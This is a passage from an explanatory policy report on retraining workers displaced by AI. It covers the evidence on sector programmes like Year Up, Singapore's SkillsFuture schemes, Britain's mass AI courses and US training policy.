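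These are large effects for training. The trials show that a sector programme can raise someone from a very low income to a modest one. Participants in the 2005 Per Scholas trial had earned an average of $13,806 in the year before they enrolled. The worker in the earlier illustration had earned $60,000 before losing $15,000 a year. A gain the size of Year Up's would recover nearly two-thirds of that loss, but there is no reason to expect the same gain for someone who starts from a good salary.

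Chetty and colleagues also tried to find out which part of the package raises earnings. They used a statistical model to predict what each participant would have earned without the programme, based on the earnings of non-participants with similar work histories, ages and neighbourhoods. Selection bias usually distorts such comparisons, so they checked the model against 37 randomised trials. Its typical error was about $2,100, similar to that of a trial. They then applied the model to Year Up sites and years that no trial had covered.

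The best predictor of earnings gains at Year Up sites was the share of participants who went into full-time jobs in the target industry within four months. The average gain was $3,040 a year at sites where fewer than 31% did so, compared with $10,163 at sites where at least 80% did. Year Up teaches much the same material at every site, so differences in teaching are unlikely to explain the gap. A strong local economy might, because it would raise both placements and pay. The economists calculate that selection bias could, in the worst case, account for 88% of the pattern.

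Within five years, 90% of participants had changed employers, and those who had were still earning $5,762 more than predicted, so a good first job doesn't fully explain the gains. Placement seems to get people into a line of work where later jobs also pay better. However, Chetty leads an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes.

### Failed copies and rejected applicants

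These results have been difficult to repeat. All four organisations in WorkAdvance followed the same model, but MDRC found no earnings gain at one of them, St. Nicks Alliance in New York. The organisations with more experience of running sector programmes generally did better, and Per Scholas had run them for years. In a 2026 review of the trials, published by the AI company Anthropic, David Roodman and Maxim Massenkoff also concluded that attempts to copy the successful programmes have often failed.

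The clearest example is VIDA, a programme in the Rio Grande Valley of Texas that its founders modelled on Project QUEST. In a randomised trial, it increased the number of people who gained certificates and two-year degrees but had no significant effect on earnings after three years. Holzer's prediction that higher earnings would almost certainly follow may be too optimistic, because qualifications usually raise earnings but don't guarantee it. In the federal Ready to Work trial, Abt Global found that all four programmes it tested gave people more training and credentials, with no detectable effect on employment or earnings after 18 months, though that is a short follow-up.

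The US education department's What Works Clearinghouse, which rates evidence for policymakers, pooled the QUEST trial with studies of VIDA and another Texas program modelled on QUEST, and reported no effect on earnings. Holzer objected that it counted results only from certain years, treated anything short of the usual 5% significance threshold as zero, and left out newer studies. He has a good case on the first and last points. Ignoring year nine of a nine-year study makes little sense. The case for relaxing the threshold is more doubtful, because that would let in more chance results, and the QUEST trial, with only 410 people, was already quite exposed to them.

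Chetty and colleagues estimate that Year Up's effect varied across its nine cities with a standard deviation of $7,000, which is large next to the average of $9,627. David Fein, who led the main trial, told Arnold Ventures that the programme had impressive effects in all nine. The programme also improved with time, and the estimated gain rose from $5,198 for people who enrolled in 2007 to $12,000 for those who enrolled in 2017. In one city the gain more than tripled between 2007 and 2022, while in another it stayed at around $6,800. A government that copied Year Up should probably expect gains closer to the 2007 result, at least for the first few years.

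The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues more generally in a 2020 report that trials alone cannot show which programmes will work elsewhere or at a larger scale. A trial of Per Scholas measures the combined effect of its course, its staff and its standing with New York employers. A new provider can copy the course in a few months, but it can't copy Per Scholas's relationships with those employers.

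Screening also limits whom the results apply to. It does not inflate the measured gain for people who pass, because programmes usually hold the lottery after screening, so the applicants they reject are in neither the treatment nor the control group. According to MDRC, WorkAdvance providers accepted only about one applicant in five. If 1,000 laid-off workers applied to a programme like that and 200 got in, each gaining $9,000 a year, the average gain across all 1,000 applicants would be $1,800 a year.

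Screening may be part of why the programmes work, so letting more people in could make them less effective. Employers interview the trainees because they trust the programme to have chosen well. If it admitted everyone, employers might trust it less, and then even the strongest trainees would find it harder to find jobs.

How much screening matters for AI displacement depends on who loses their job. A laid-off analyst with a degree would easily pass a tenth-grade maths test. The obstacle for that person is pay, since most sector programmes prepare people for jobs that don't require a degree. Screening is a bigger problem for a 55-year-old clerk with weak maths or poor health, who is more likely to be turned away and has fewer alternatives.

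### Programmers and young workers since 2022

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 undid much of the reasoning behind the advice to learn coding. Language models could write code well, and the ranking of jobs by risk largely reversed. Gupta and Kumar cite an estimate by Eloundou and colleagues that 80% of American workers are in jobs where language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks. The most exposed jobs were well-paid ones that required a degree, which forecasters ten years earlier had mostly thought safe.

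*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the most closely watched study of what happened next, uses payroll records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of American firms. The first version, in August 2025, reported that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. The latest version runs to June 2026 and concentrates on occupations exposed to AI as a group. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations after November 2022, while it grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest.

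News reports often turn this into a 19% fall in employment, but about half of the gap comes from growth in other jobs. The gap has widened, though. On the same measure it was 15% in July 2025. (The 13% that made headlines that year came from a different calculation, which adjusted for events at each firm.)

The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they let many more go. Older workers in exposed occupations had no comparable gap, and base pay barely adjusted. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in jobs where people use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can more easily replace textbook knowledge, which is most of what new graduates offer, than knowledge gained on the job.

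They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and give several reasons for caution. Young people's employment in exposed and less exposed jobs had diverged before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education. It is also larger in their sample, which leans towards larger firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys.

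The main rival explanation is the sharp rise in interest rates that began in March 2022. Technology firms had expanded quickly when borrowing was cheap, and a firm that wants to shrink without layoffs stops hiring juniors first. One would therefore expect entry-level jobs to fall in 2023 even without language models.

*How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) summarises the attempts to separate the two causes. Tucker used government records and found a 12.4% decline in employment among exposed workers aged 22 to 24, and attributed up to a quarter of it, or about 3 of the 12 points, to monetary policy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained after they allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and also when they excluded technology firms and computing jobs. The gap has also kept widening long after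 rates peaked. Interest rates probably explain some of the decline, but it would be hard to attribute most of it to them.

Other findings fit the AI explanation less well. Meng and Chen report that young workers in the same occupations suffered similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, when AI could not have been responsible. Firms may always cut junior office jobs first when they are nervous. The Danish results mentioned earlier also count against AI as the cause, and a 2026 study by Baird and colleagues found a positive link between AI and entry-level hiring.

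Studies that find no effect on total employment don't settle the question either. Surveys suggest that Americans use generative AI for 4% to 6% of their working hours and save about 2% of their hours as a result. Meng and Chen found that even if firms cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, the effect would be too small for the estimates they re-examined from two surveys to rule out. But with savings this small, AI could account for the whole 19% gap only if the savings fell very heavily on junior work, or if firms were cutting back in expectation of what AI will soon do.

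AI has probably caused part of the decline in entry-level hiring, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. Someone deciding whether to retrain as a programmer may not need one, because the entry-level jobs that coding courses lead to have become harder to get, whatever the cause.

The implications for older career changers are less clear. The payroll study sorts workers by age and finds no gap among older ones, but most 45-year-olds in exposed jobs have twenty years' experience, which a 45-year-old who has just finished a data science course lacks. If firms want experience rather than age itself, a 45-year-old beginner may face the same market as a 22-year-old.

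The British government's scholarships ended in 2024–25 as planned. Most of the universities expect to keep their conversion courses going, but governments have turned to short courses in using AI. Year Up's results have held up better than the general advice to learn coding. Chetty and colleagues estimate that the programme raised the annual earnings of people who enrolled in 2022 by $9,077 two years later. That gain is below the 2017 peak, though the difference could be due to chance. By 2024, payroll data already showed the slowdown in hiring young people for jobs exposed to AI.

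## Singapore's national training system, 2015–2025

In 2015 Singapore launched SkillsFuture, a national programme that expanded the country's existing support for adult training. It is open to almost any adult citizen, whereas the American programmes described earlier mainly serve people who are out of work or on low incomes. A Singaporean accountant who expects AI to take over her work can therefore retrain while she still has a job.

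The system offers workers three main routes. They can take a short course and pay part of the fee from a personal credit. They can join a Career Transition Programme, which trains people for a new occupation and then helps them look for work (train-and-place). Or they can join a Career Conversion Programme (CCP), in which an employer hires them first and the state subsidises their wages while they learn (place-and-train). SkillsFuture Singapore ran the credit and the Career Transition Programme, and Workforce Singapore ran the CCP, until the government merged the two agencies in 2026.

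### The training credit

Singaporeans receive a credit of S$500 (a little under US$400) when they turn 25. The state pays up to 70% of the fee for approved courses, and the credit goes towards the rest. In 2020 the government gave everyone aged 25 and over another S$500, to use by the end of 2025. In May 2024 it added S$4,000 for people aged 40 and over, along with fee subsidies of up to 90%. The Ministry of Education's *Career Impact of SkillsFuture Credits, Mid-Career Training Allowance and Level-Up Programme* (2025), a reply to members of parliament, explains that the age limit was set because workers over 40 may face a higher risk of having outdated skills, and because family and work make it harder for them to take a long course. The S$4,000 can be spent on over 7,000 courses that the government has picked to improve job prospects.

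In the first year, just over 36,000 people claimed about S$24 million, or roughly S$670 each. The claims are small partly because course subsidies are deducted first. With a 90% subsidy, a student owes only S$600 for a S$6,000 course. Lost wages usually cost far more. Since May 2025, people aged 40 and over on long full-time courses have been able to claim half their recent average income, up to S$3,000 a month, for a total of two years. Because of the cap, someone who earned S$10,000 a month would get only 30% of it. According to SkillsFuture Singapore's *More Than 1 in 2 Eligible Singaporeans Aged 30-75 Utilised SkillsFuture Credit* (2026), 5,300 people received this support in 2025.

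By the end of 2025 about 46% of eligible people had used their credit, according to the Ministry of Education's *Breakdown of SkillsFuture Credit Utilisation by Age* (2026). The rate was 55% for people aged 40 to 59 and 34% for those aged 60 and over.

Roughly a quarter of the people who used the 2020 SkillsFuture Credit top-up waited until the last three months before it expired. Take-up was about 30% at the end of September 2025, according to the Ministry of Education's *Reasons for Low Take-Up Rate of $500 SkillsFuture Credit Top-Up* (2025), and about 40% by the deadline, according to its *Data on Profile of Persons with Forfeited SkillsFuture Credits* (2026). The ministry points out that many others train at their employer's expense, as about 241,000 people did in 2024.

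The ministry does not track use of the top-up by income, but there is some evidence on who takes subsidised courses. In *Drivers of Skills Accumulation in Singapore*, Chia, Ang and Lee (2025) matched a national survey with official training records and found that people on SkillsFuture-funded courses were more likely than other trainees to lack a diploma and to work for small or medium-sized employers.

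### Fraud, and France's learning account

In 2017 a criminal syndicate obtained about S$39.9 million from SkillsFuture. The money came from grants for employer-sponsored training, not from individuals' credits. SkillsFuture Singapore's *Last Two Members of Criminal Syndicate Convicted* (2023) describes how the syndicate registered nine dormant companies, six as employers and three as training providers. Between April and October it submitted 8,391 claims for course subsidies on behalf of 25,141 supposed employees. None of them worked for the companies, and no courses took place. The last two members to be convicted each received about 14 years in prison.

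In France, fraudsters targeted individual learning accounts (the *compte personnel de formation*), which also began in 2015. Since 2019 most workers have received €500 a year, up to €5,000 in total, and an app lets them book courses without involving an employer. Workers started about 2 million courses in 2021, and driving lessons were among the most popular. Fraudsters phoned and texted account holders to get their login details or enrol them in worthless courses. Tracfin, France's financial intelligence unit, reported about €43 million of suspected fraud in 2021. Parliament banned this kind of cold-calling in December 2022, and the government tightened identity checks.

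Since May 2024 French account holders have had to pay towards each course, initially €100, though jobseekers are exempt. Enrolments had already fallen by roughly a third between 2021 and 2023, so the fee can't explain that drop. A flat fee discourages people from taking courses they don't much want, but it is hardest on the low-paid. Singapore's credit can cover a student's whole share of the cost, which avoids that problem but gives people less reason to choose carefully, especially when the credit is about to expire.

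### Training first, then looking for a job

The Career Transition Programme began in 2022. Its courses last up to a year, and by July 2025 there were about 330 of them in 21 sectors. The S$4,000 credit seems to have made them much more popular. The number of people taking them rose from about 1,500 to about 8,500 in the credit's first year.

SkillsFuture Singapore reports that 51% of the 15,000 people who finished training by June 2025 had a new job or role within six months. The rate was lower for courses in information and communications technology, at 44% among the 8,000 people who finished one by March 2025, according to the Ministry of Education's *Outcomes and Effectiveness of AI-Related SkillsFuture Programmes* (2026). The two counts end three months apart, but together they imply a rate of around 60% in all other fields. The lower rate for computing would fit the slowdown in entry-level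 hiring that researchers have found in the United States. It could also mean that the computing courses were worse or attracted people with poorer job prospects.

None of these figures has a control group. The ministry has not tracked the trainees' wages either, saying that many factors affect pay. But Singapore has the wage records to build a comparison group, and has already built one for the CCP.

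### Hiring first, then training

In a Career Conversion Programme (CCP), a firm hires a jobseeker for a type of work the government expects to grow and trains them for three to 24 months. Since April 2024, the state has paid up to 70% of the salary, capped at S$5,000 a month. For people over 40 and the long-term unemployed, it pays up to 90%, capped at S$7,500 a month.

Zhang and Ng (2025), in *Impact Evaluation of Workforce Singapore's Place-and-Train Career Conversion Programme*, studied over 17,900 people who joined the programme between 2017 and 2022. Both are economists at the Ministry of Manpower, and the Ministry of Trade and Industry published their work. They used government records to match each year's participants with non-participants of similar age, sex, industry and firm size, and with similar wages and months worked over the previous three years. They then compared the two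 groups' wage growth. If participants' pay rose from S$4,000 to S$4,600 while the others' rose from S$4,000 to S$4,360, the estimated effect would be S$240.

Participants' wages were 2.5% higher than the comparison group's in the year of placement and 5.8% to 6.5% higher in the next four years. The gain was larger for people aged 40 and over (8.8%, against 5.7% for younger participants) and for workers outside professional, managerial and technical jobs (7.0%, against 5.0% for those in them). These gains are useful but small compared with the cost of losing a job. For a worker whose pay fell from S$6,000 to S$4,500 a month, a 6% gain would recover S$270 of the S$1,500 lost.

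For employment, Zhang and Ng instead compared participants with similar people who had started a new job in the same month without the scheme. From three to 24 months after placement, the share of participants in work was on average 3.9 percentage points higher. At 24 months, 90.3% of participants were in work, compared with 86.6% of the comparison group.

In August 2026 the Ministry of Manpower told parliament in its *Written Answer to PQ on Effectiveness of SkillsFuture programmes* (2026) that about 90 in 100 CCP participants stayed employed for at least 24 months. Nearly 87 in 100 similar job changers were also in work after two years, so at most about 4 in every 100 participants owe their employment to the scheme.

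The ministry also said that about seven in ten participants earned more than in their last job. The nearest benchmark is *Retrenched PMETs who return on lower pay see median 25% wage cut* (Low, 2026), which covers professionals, managers, executives and technicians who had been retrenched, Singapore's official term for being made redundant. About six in ten of those who found work again earned more than before. The two groups are not matched, but the shares earning more differ by only about ten percentage points.

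Even the 3.9-point gain may be too high. Zhang and Ng left out participants who had spent less than three months with the firm that hired them, and they do not describe a similar exclusion for the comparison group. If 4% of participants left early and were out of work two years later, excluding them would be enough to produce the whole gap at 24 months.

The wage estimate has a different weakness, because its comparison group could include people who were not changing jobs. Workers often move to get a pay rise, so some of the 6% may come from moving rather than from the training. The estimate could also be too low, if the matching paired participants who had just lost a job with people whose jobs were still secure. Employers also choose whom to hire, and they can learn things in interviews that wage records don't contain, so the people they pick might have done better than their matches without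 any help.

Zhang and Ng do not compare the gains with the cost. At the 90% rate, the state would pay S$27,000 to subsidise six months of a S$5,000 salary. The average gain for workers aged 40 and over would add S$440 a month to that salary, so the extra pay would take about five years to equal the subsidy. Some of the subsidy will also have gone to firms that would have hired and trained the same people without it.

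### Three studies of qualifications

The Ministry of Trade and Industry has published similar studies of other schemes. *Returns to Singapore Workforce Skills Qualifications (WSQ) Training* (Teo and Wen, 2018) covers a national system of stackable credentials, in which short modules count towards a full qualification. *Impact of Academic Continuing Education and Training Post-Diploma Programme* (Khoo and Yuen, 2024) covers mostly part-time polytechnic courses for people who already have a diploma or degree. *Impact of SkillsFuture Work-Study Programme on Wage Outcomes of Participants* (Ling and Tan, 2024) covers a place-and-train scheme for recent graduates of polytechnics and vocational colleges.

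| | Teo and Wen | Khoo and Yuen | Ling and Tan |
|---|---|---|---|
| People studied | Trainees from 2011–14 | People who completed courses begun in 2012–19 | 2,544 people who completed the scheme in 2018–21 |
| Comparison group | Similar people who trained two years later | Similar people who did not enrol | Similar graduates who went straight into work |
| Wages afterwards | 0.8% higher for short modules, 5.8% for a full qualification | 4.6% to 10.8% higher | 6% to 11% higher |
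| Employment afterwards | 3.5 points higher for modules and 2.6 for a full qualification, among people who had been out of work | 3.0 to 8.3 points higher | Not studied |
| Follow-up | One year | Until 2020 | Up to four years |

Teo and Wen handled selection bias best, by comparing trainees with future trainees. For example, they compared the 2013 wages of someone who trained in 2012 with the 2013 wages of someone who would train in 2014. This accounts for lasting differences in motivation but not for why people train when they do. Some sign up because their work has started to go badly. If the 2014 trainee's pay was already falling in 2013, the 2012 trainee would look better off even if the course had no effect.

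The post-diploma results are less convincing. Students already earned 6.8% to 16.8% more than the comparison group while they were still taking the course, and the range was lower after they graduated. It seems more likely that people whose careers were already advancing chose to enrol than that employers rewarded people for studying. Khoo and Yuen also counted only students who finished, and reported only the wage estimates that were statistically significant. Both choices probably inflate the figures. Few of these students were displaced workers. In the 2019 group, the average age was 32 and 89% had a job before they started.

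Ling and Tan matched work-study participants with graduates who had similar grades and had taken similar courses. Polytechnic graduates who completed the scheme earned about 9% more than their matches one to two years later, and 6% more in the following two years. Vocational graduates earned about 11% more in both periods. As with the CCP, employers chose the participants, so the same doubt applies. The participants had not lost jobs, but American payroll data suggest that their age group has had the most trouble entering AI-exposed occupations. The state offers firms up to S$15,000 for each graduate they take on, which might offset some of their reluctance to hire juniors.

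### Do short courses raise pay?

Chia and colleagues at Singapore's Institute for Adult Learning found no significant wage gain from training by itself. They used a survey of the same 2,004 people in 2017 and 2021 to compare each person's pay at the two dates, which removes the influence of personal characteristics that stay constant, such as ability. The estimated gains in hourly wages ranged from 0.1% to 0.4%, depending on workers' education, and none was distinguishable from zero.

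Differences in method explain some of the apparent conflict between this result and the ministry's studies. The survey counts all organised training, including courses unrelated to work. The calculation also holds constant a person's qualifications and the demands of their job. If a course helps someone get a diploma and move into more skilled work, the calculation attributes the pay rise to the diploma and the new job, not to the course. Since the CCP works by moving people into new jobs, this method would miss much of its effect.

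For short courses, the two sets of results are close. Teo and Wen's 0.8% for modules would be worth S$40 a month to someone earning S$5,000. Trainees are more positive. In SkillsFuture Singapore's own survey for 2025, 73% said their course had improved their work to a large extent. Both findings could be true if employers keep most of the benefit or people do the same job better without being paid more. Chia and colleagues also found that training improved job security and job prospects, mostly for workers without a diploma or degree. But these workers were less than half as likely as degree holders to take job-related training.

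Most trainees still take short courses. SkillsFuture supported training for 606,000 people in 2025, of whom 123,000 took the longer or more job-focused kinds that the agency calls "substantive". The evaluation of the Career Conversion Programmes (CCP) covers about 3,000 participants a year. The government could fund many more CCP places, but each needs an employer willing to hire someone new to the work.

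## Mass AI courses and new government units, 2025–2026

Unlike Singapore's conversion programmes, online courses don't depend on finding an employer with a job to fill. In 2025 and 2026, several governments made AI courses a large part of their response to generative AI. Most of these courses teach people to use AI in their current jobs, so they are upskilling rather than retraining.

### Britain's target of 10 million workers

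In June 2025 the British government and 11 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Barclays, set out to train 7.5 million workers in AI by 2030. On 28 January 2026 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, raised the target to 10 million, nearly a third of the workforce. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, Kendall (2026) also conceded that because of AI "some jobs will go", but said "others will be created in their place". She said people were already worried about entry-level jobs for graduates in finance, business and law.

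The shortest courses take less than 20 minutes, according to the UK government's *Free AI training for all*, a press release from the same day. They teach people to use simple AI tools to draft text, create content and do administrative tasks. The companies also run longer courses, some lasting six weeks. Anyone who finishes a course covering six basic skills gets a virtual badge. The government's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* includes understanding the risks of AI and checking its output for errors.

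For someone who has never used a chatbot, 20 minutes on what it can do and when to distrust it is probably worthwhile. But the press release calls the programme the biggest targeted training effort since the founding of the Open University, which teaches degrees by distance learning. An explanatory note compares the 10 million workers the programme aims to reach with the about 2 million people who have Open University degrees, which counts a short online course the same as a degree.

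The courses are on the AI Skills Hub, a website PwC UK (2026) designed with the public agency Innovate UK. *The real cost of the UK's free AI training for all*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, argues that all 14 foundation courses come from large American organisations and promote those organisations' platforms. It also says that the wider site lists courses that no longer exist or that misstate British law. In FE Week's *AI Skills Hub risks copy and paste of past failure*, a critic named Pember called the site hard to navigate and said it was unclear how the courses fitted national digital skills standards.

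### What the figures count

By January 2026 the companies had reported 1,001,147 completed courses, according to the UK government's *AI Skills Boost*. These ranged from introductory lessons to advanced training in machine learning, and some learners were the companies' customers and clients. By April the total had reached 1.7 million.

The target is a number of workers, but these totals are course completions, so someone who completes four courses counts four times. Completions rose by about 700,000 between January and April. At that pace they would pass 10 million in the first half of 2029, well before the deadline. But if learners had completed an average of three courses each, the programme would have reached only 3.3 million people by then.

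The hub accounts for little of the total. It had 65,965 registered learners on 24 April 2026, or one for every 26 completed courses, according to a written answer published by UK Parliament (2026). People probably took most of the courses on the companies' own training sites. Some of that training would have happened without the government. In the January press release, the head of Microsoft UK says that Microsoft had already trained more than 1.5 million people in AI in Britain, more than the whole programme had reported by then.

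Learners collect badges, and the government's updates report registrations and completions, but not whether anyone kept a job, found a new one or earned more. Kendall told the Bloomberg audience that employers are more likely to hire people with AI skills and pay them more. That may well be true, but because of selection bias it is weak evidence of a course's effect.

Tax records could help answer this. The government's new research institute for the economics of AI is exploring access to data held by HMRC, the tax authority. If the training companies recorded who took which course and when, researchers could follow learners' earnings. They would still need a comparison group, which the government could create by inviting some areas or employers to join before others.

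More is known about who takes a longer course, the apprenticeship in AI and automation that the government approved in December 2025. It is at Level 4, roughly the standard of a first year at university. A minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Apprentices* (2026) reports 500 starts by April 2026. Of these apprentices, 86% had already worked for their employer for more than a year, and about 70 were newer. The apprenticeship is much more serious than the badge, but it too has mostly gone to people who already had a job.

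### The AI and the Future of Work Unit

In January 2026 Kendall also set up the AI and the Future of Work Unit inside the technology department. The unit was to study AI's effects on employment, advise on when new policies should begin, and bring departments together behind a plan of practical help for workers. Its expert advisory panel included the economist Diane Coyle, the employers' group CBI and the trade union Prospect. Neither the speech nor the press release gave a level of job loss at which the government would do more.

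The unit had been separate for less than five months when the government merged it into a new AI Economics Institute, run jointly by the Treasury and the technology department. The Nobel Prize-winning economist Simon Johnson chairs the institute, which is taking over the unit's access to LinkedIn data. More than 20 large companies have agreed to share information on how they use AI, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to collaborate.

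The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) states that the institute "is not a policy-setting body". The institute continues the unit's work programme, but individual departments still make the decisions. Better data would be very useful, because economists agree on little about AI and employment. But data doesn't replace a plan for helping workers, and the institute has less authority to produce one than Kendall promised the unit would have.

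In July Andy Burnham became prime minister, and his new government decided to disband the technology department (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). An AI taskforce under a new minister for AI took over the general strategy. The 2026 Budget gave the institute £23 million.

### The June 2026 funding

The institute's launch was part of a larger announcement on 8 June. The UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* describes more than £200 million of support for adopting AI. The largest item, £100 million, expands a scheme that matches British companies with British AI suppliers and helps them with skills. Another £53 million funds other adoption and innovation projects. Each of the government's AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for AI infrastructure, also gets £5 million to help local firms adopt AI and train staff.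 Most of the money therefore supports businesses adopting AI, although their workers may get some training as a result.

*Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (Kendall, 2026) announced measures aimed more directly at jobs. An alliance of unions and employers would get an initial £20 million to study how entry-level work is changing and how firms could redesign junior roles. School leavers in the North West with few or no qualifications could attend a free summer course in basic AI skills. Unlike the online courses, it would lead to a job, because everyone who completed it would be guaranteed an apprenticeship.

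These places are for young people. In January, the government had also announced TechLocal, with £27 million over four years, partly to help employers fill or create up to 1,000 technology jobs, or at most one for every 10,000 workers it aims to train.

In August an MP asked what the Department for Work and Pensions was doing to reduce the risk of displacement. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), listed the research institute, free AI courses, and training and placements for young people. It included nothing specifically for adults who had already lost their jobs. A November answer about entry-level jobs, also titled *Employment* (2026), gave much the same list and said there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today". That is a reasonable statement about layoffs, but it doesn't address slower hiring into entry-level jobs.

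### Doubts within government

On 30 November 2026 Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other parliamentary committees, and read out a letter from the AI Security Institute, a specialist body within government (House of Commons Liaison Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The institute warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. An AI-assisted cyber-attack had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and the precautions had disrupted new benefit claims.

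Burnham also admitted that he had underestimated AI. *What's Plan B?* (Freedman, 2026) quotes the prime minister telling the committee that giving AI its own cabinet post had not seemed clearly necessary at first. His admission concerned how seriously the government had taken AI, not whether the courses worked.

Kendall, by then out of the cabinet, published a post the same day titled *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026). She argued that AI had to be a top priority for government and that "This has not been the case so far." She described its effect on jobs as arguably more immediate than the existential risks that had dominated public debate, and predicted that some jobs would disappear. She wanted every department to have a named AI minister and a strategy.

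Freedman also highlights Kendall's point that the recommendations in a recent report on youth unemployment by the former minister Alan Milburn assume plenty of jobs will be available. The report acknowledges that AI could have a big impact, but Freedman says it has no alternative plan if that happens. Britain's mass AI courses also assume that there will be plenty of jobs.

### Federal training in the United States

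American policy also began with AI literacy. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed the Department of Labor to use available discretionary money to quickly retrain people displaced by AI. It also called for a research hub in the department to study AI's effects on work. In August the department encouraged states to spend WIOA money on AI literacy, and in February 2026 it published a framework for what such courses should teach. This guidance doesn't increase the training budget, so a state that pays for more AI courses has less for other help.

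The Trump administration wanted to cut that budget. Its spending request for 2026 would have merged much of federal job training into a single grant to states, called Make America Skilled Again. States would have had to spend at least a tenth of it on apprenticeships. Congress had merged training programmes before, in 1973 and 1998, but this proposal would also have cut funding by about $1.6 billion. Congress kept the separate programmes in its spending law for 2026.

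Workforce Pell became law in July 2025. From July 2026, it extends Pell grants for low-income students to job-related courses of 8 to 15 weeks. Most students previously needed a longer course to qualify. At least 70% of students must complete the course, and at least 70% of those who finish must be in work about six months later. The law also limits tuition fees based on graduates' earnings.

These rules make colleges track students' jobs and pay, which Britain's badge scheme does not. But without a control group, they don't measure the effect of a course. A college could also meet them more easily by admitting people with better prospects, and local offices had the same incentive under the Job Training Partnership Act.

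Outside the federal government, the non-profit RAISE US has $500 million and is working with four states. Its funding is about a quarter of what WIOA's two adult streams cost nationally in the year to June 2016, so it could make a noticeable difference in those states if it spends the money quickly. Whether displaced workers benefit will depend on how much of the spending leads to jobs they can get.

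### The European Union and India

From February 2025, the European Union's AI Act required organisations that supply or use AI systems to take steps to make their staff sufficiently AI-literate, taking account of their experience and the setting in which they use AI. This duty reaches workers who would never visit a government website, but not people who have lost their jobs, because it works through employers. The EU's wider target for adult learning, which predates ChatGPT, is also based on participation, with the aim that 60% of adults take part in training every year by 2030.

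In November 2025 India's electronics and IT ministry launched YUVA AI for All, a free online course that takes about four and a half hours, much longer than Britain's shortest courses. Learners who finish receive a government certificate. The ministry aimed to give 10 million people basic AI skills, the same target as Britain's but less than 1% of India's population of about 1.4 billion.

### Can AI skills protect jobs?

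Ministers have a serious argument for teaching everyone to use AI. In both of her 2026 speeches, Kendall said that the countries that gained most from earlier technologies were those that adopted them most widely, not necessarily those that invented them. The British government estimates that AI adoption could raise output by up to £140 billion a year. Higher productivity lets firms lower prices or raise wages, so people buy more and firms need more workers.

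Whether that saves jobs at a particular firm depends on how much demand grows. Suppose 100 people handle 100 insurance claims a day, and AI lets each of them handle a quarter more. The firm now needs only 80 people for the same work. If lower prices attract enough customers to raise the number of claims to 125 a day, all 100 people keep their jobs. If it rises only to 110, the firm needs 88 people and 12 lose their jobs.

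Training all 100 people to use AI doesn't change that calculation. A good course might help one of them keep one of the 88 jobs, but then someone else has to leave. The training could even bring the cuts forward if a lack of skills had kept the firm from using AI.

The government could reply that a firm that adopts AI too slowly may lose customers to a competitor, which would put all 100 jobs at risk. That is a good reason to train staff. The American payroll data also offers some support for teaching people to work alongside AI, since young people's employment held up better in jobs where workers mostly use AI to help with their own tasks. But the employer usually decides whether AI helps a worker or takes over the work.

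New demand may also create jobs elsewhere. Customers who save money on insurance might spend it on home repairs or care for an elderly parent. To take one of those jobs, a displaced claims handler would need to learn a different occupation, and perhaps get a licence or move house, which takes much more than knowing how to draft an email with AI.

Mughal and Zafar (2026), in *Britain cannot upskill its way out of the youth jobs crisis*, similarly argue that giving young people more skills cannot solve a shortage of entry-level jobs. If 50 people apply for one junior post, a badge may help an applicant when nobody else has one, but if all 50 have one, it gives none of them an advantage and 49 are still looking for work.

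Euan Blair, whose company Multiverse trains workers in AI and is a partner in the British programme, calls AI upskilling "the best possible insurance policy against the changes automation will bring". An AI course may make the person who takes it less likely to lose their job, but unlike insurance, it provides no income if they are laid off.

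## Studies of retraining for workers exposed to AI, 2025–2026

Three American studies from 2025 and 2026 looked at how well existing programmes could help people who lose their jobs. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three universities found large earnings gains among trainees from AI-exposed occupations. A paper with a co-author at Google DeepMind found that few people moved into work that was harder to automate. A review of randomised trials, published by Anthropic, found an average gain too small to offset mass job loss. Google DeepMind and Anthropic develop the technology that might displace these workers, so they have an interest in the findings.

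### Trainees from exposed occupations

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, started with records of over 1.6 million periods of training under WIOA and its predecessor between 2012 and 2023. They compared each trainee with someone who had received only job-search help, left their programme in the same year, and come from the same broad occupational group with a similar level of AI exposure. An algorithm picked the closest match among these people on age, sex, education, income, location and other characteristics. The researchers estimated the effect of training as the difference in pay between trainees and their matches over the next three quarters.

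Hyman and colleagues divided occupations into a more exposed and a less exposed half. Trainees from the more exposed half earned about $1,470 a quarter more, in 2010 dollars, than the workers they were matched with, or around 14% of their previous pay. This gain was about 25% smaller than the gain for trainees from the less exposed half. The records also show which occupation each person was training for, and those who aimed at highly exposed work gained $1,039 a quarter, which Hyman and colleagues call a 29% penalty.

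The 29% figure is calculated against the $1,470 average for everyone from exposed jobs, including those who were aiming at another exposed job. The abstract, however, describes it as a comparison between people who trained for exposed work and people who chose more general training. The figure doesn't measure what a given worker would lose by choosing one over the other, both because of this benchmark and because people who pick different courses also differ in other ways.

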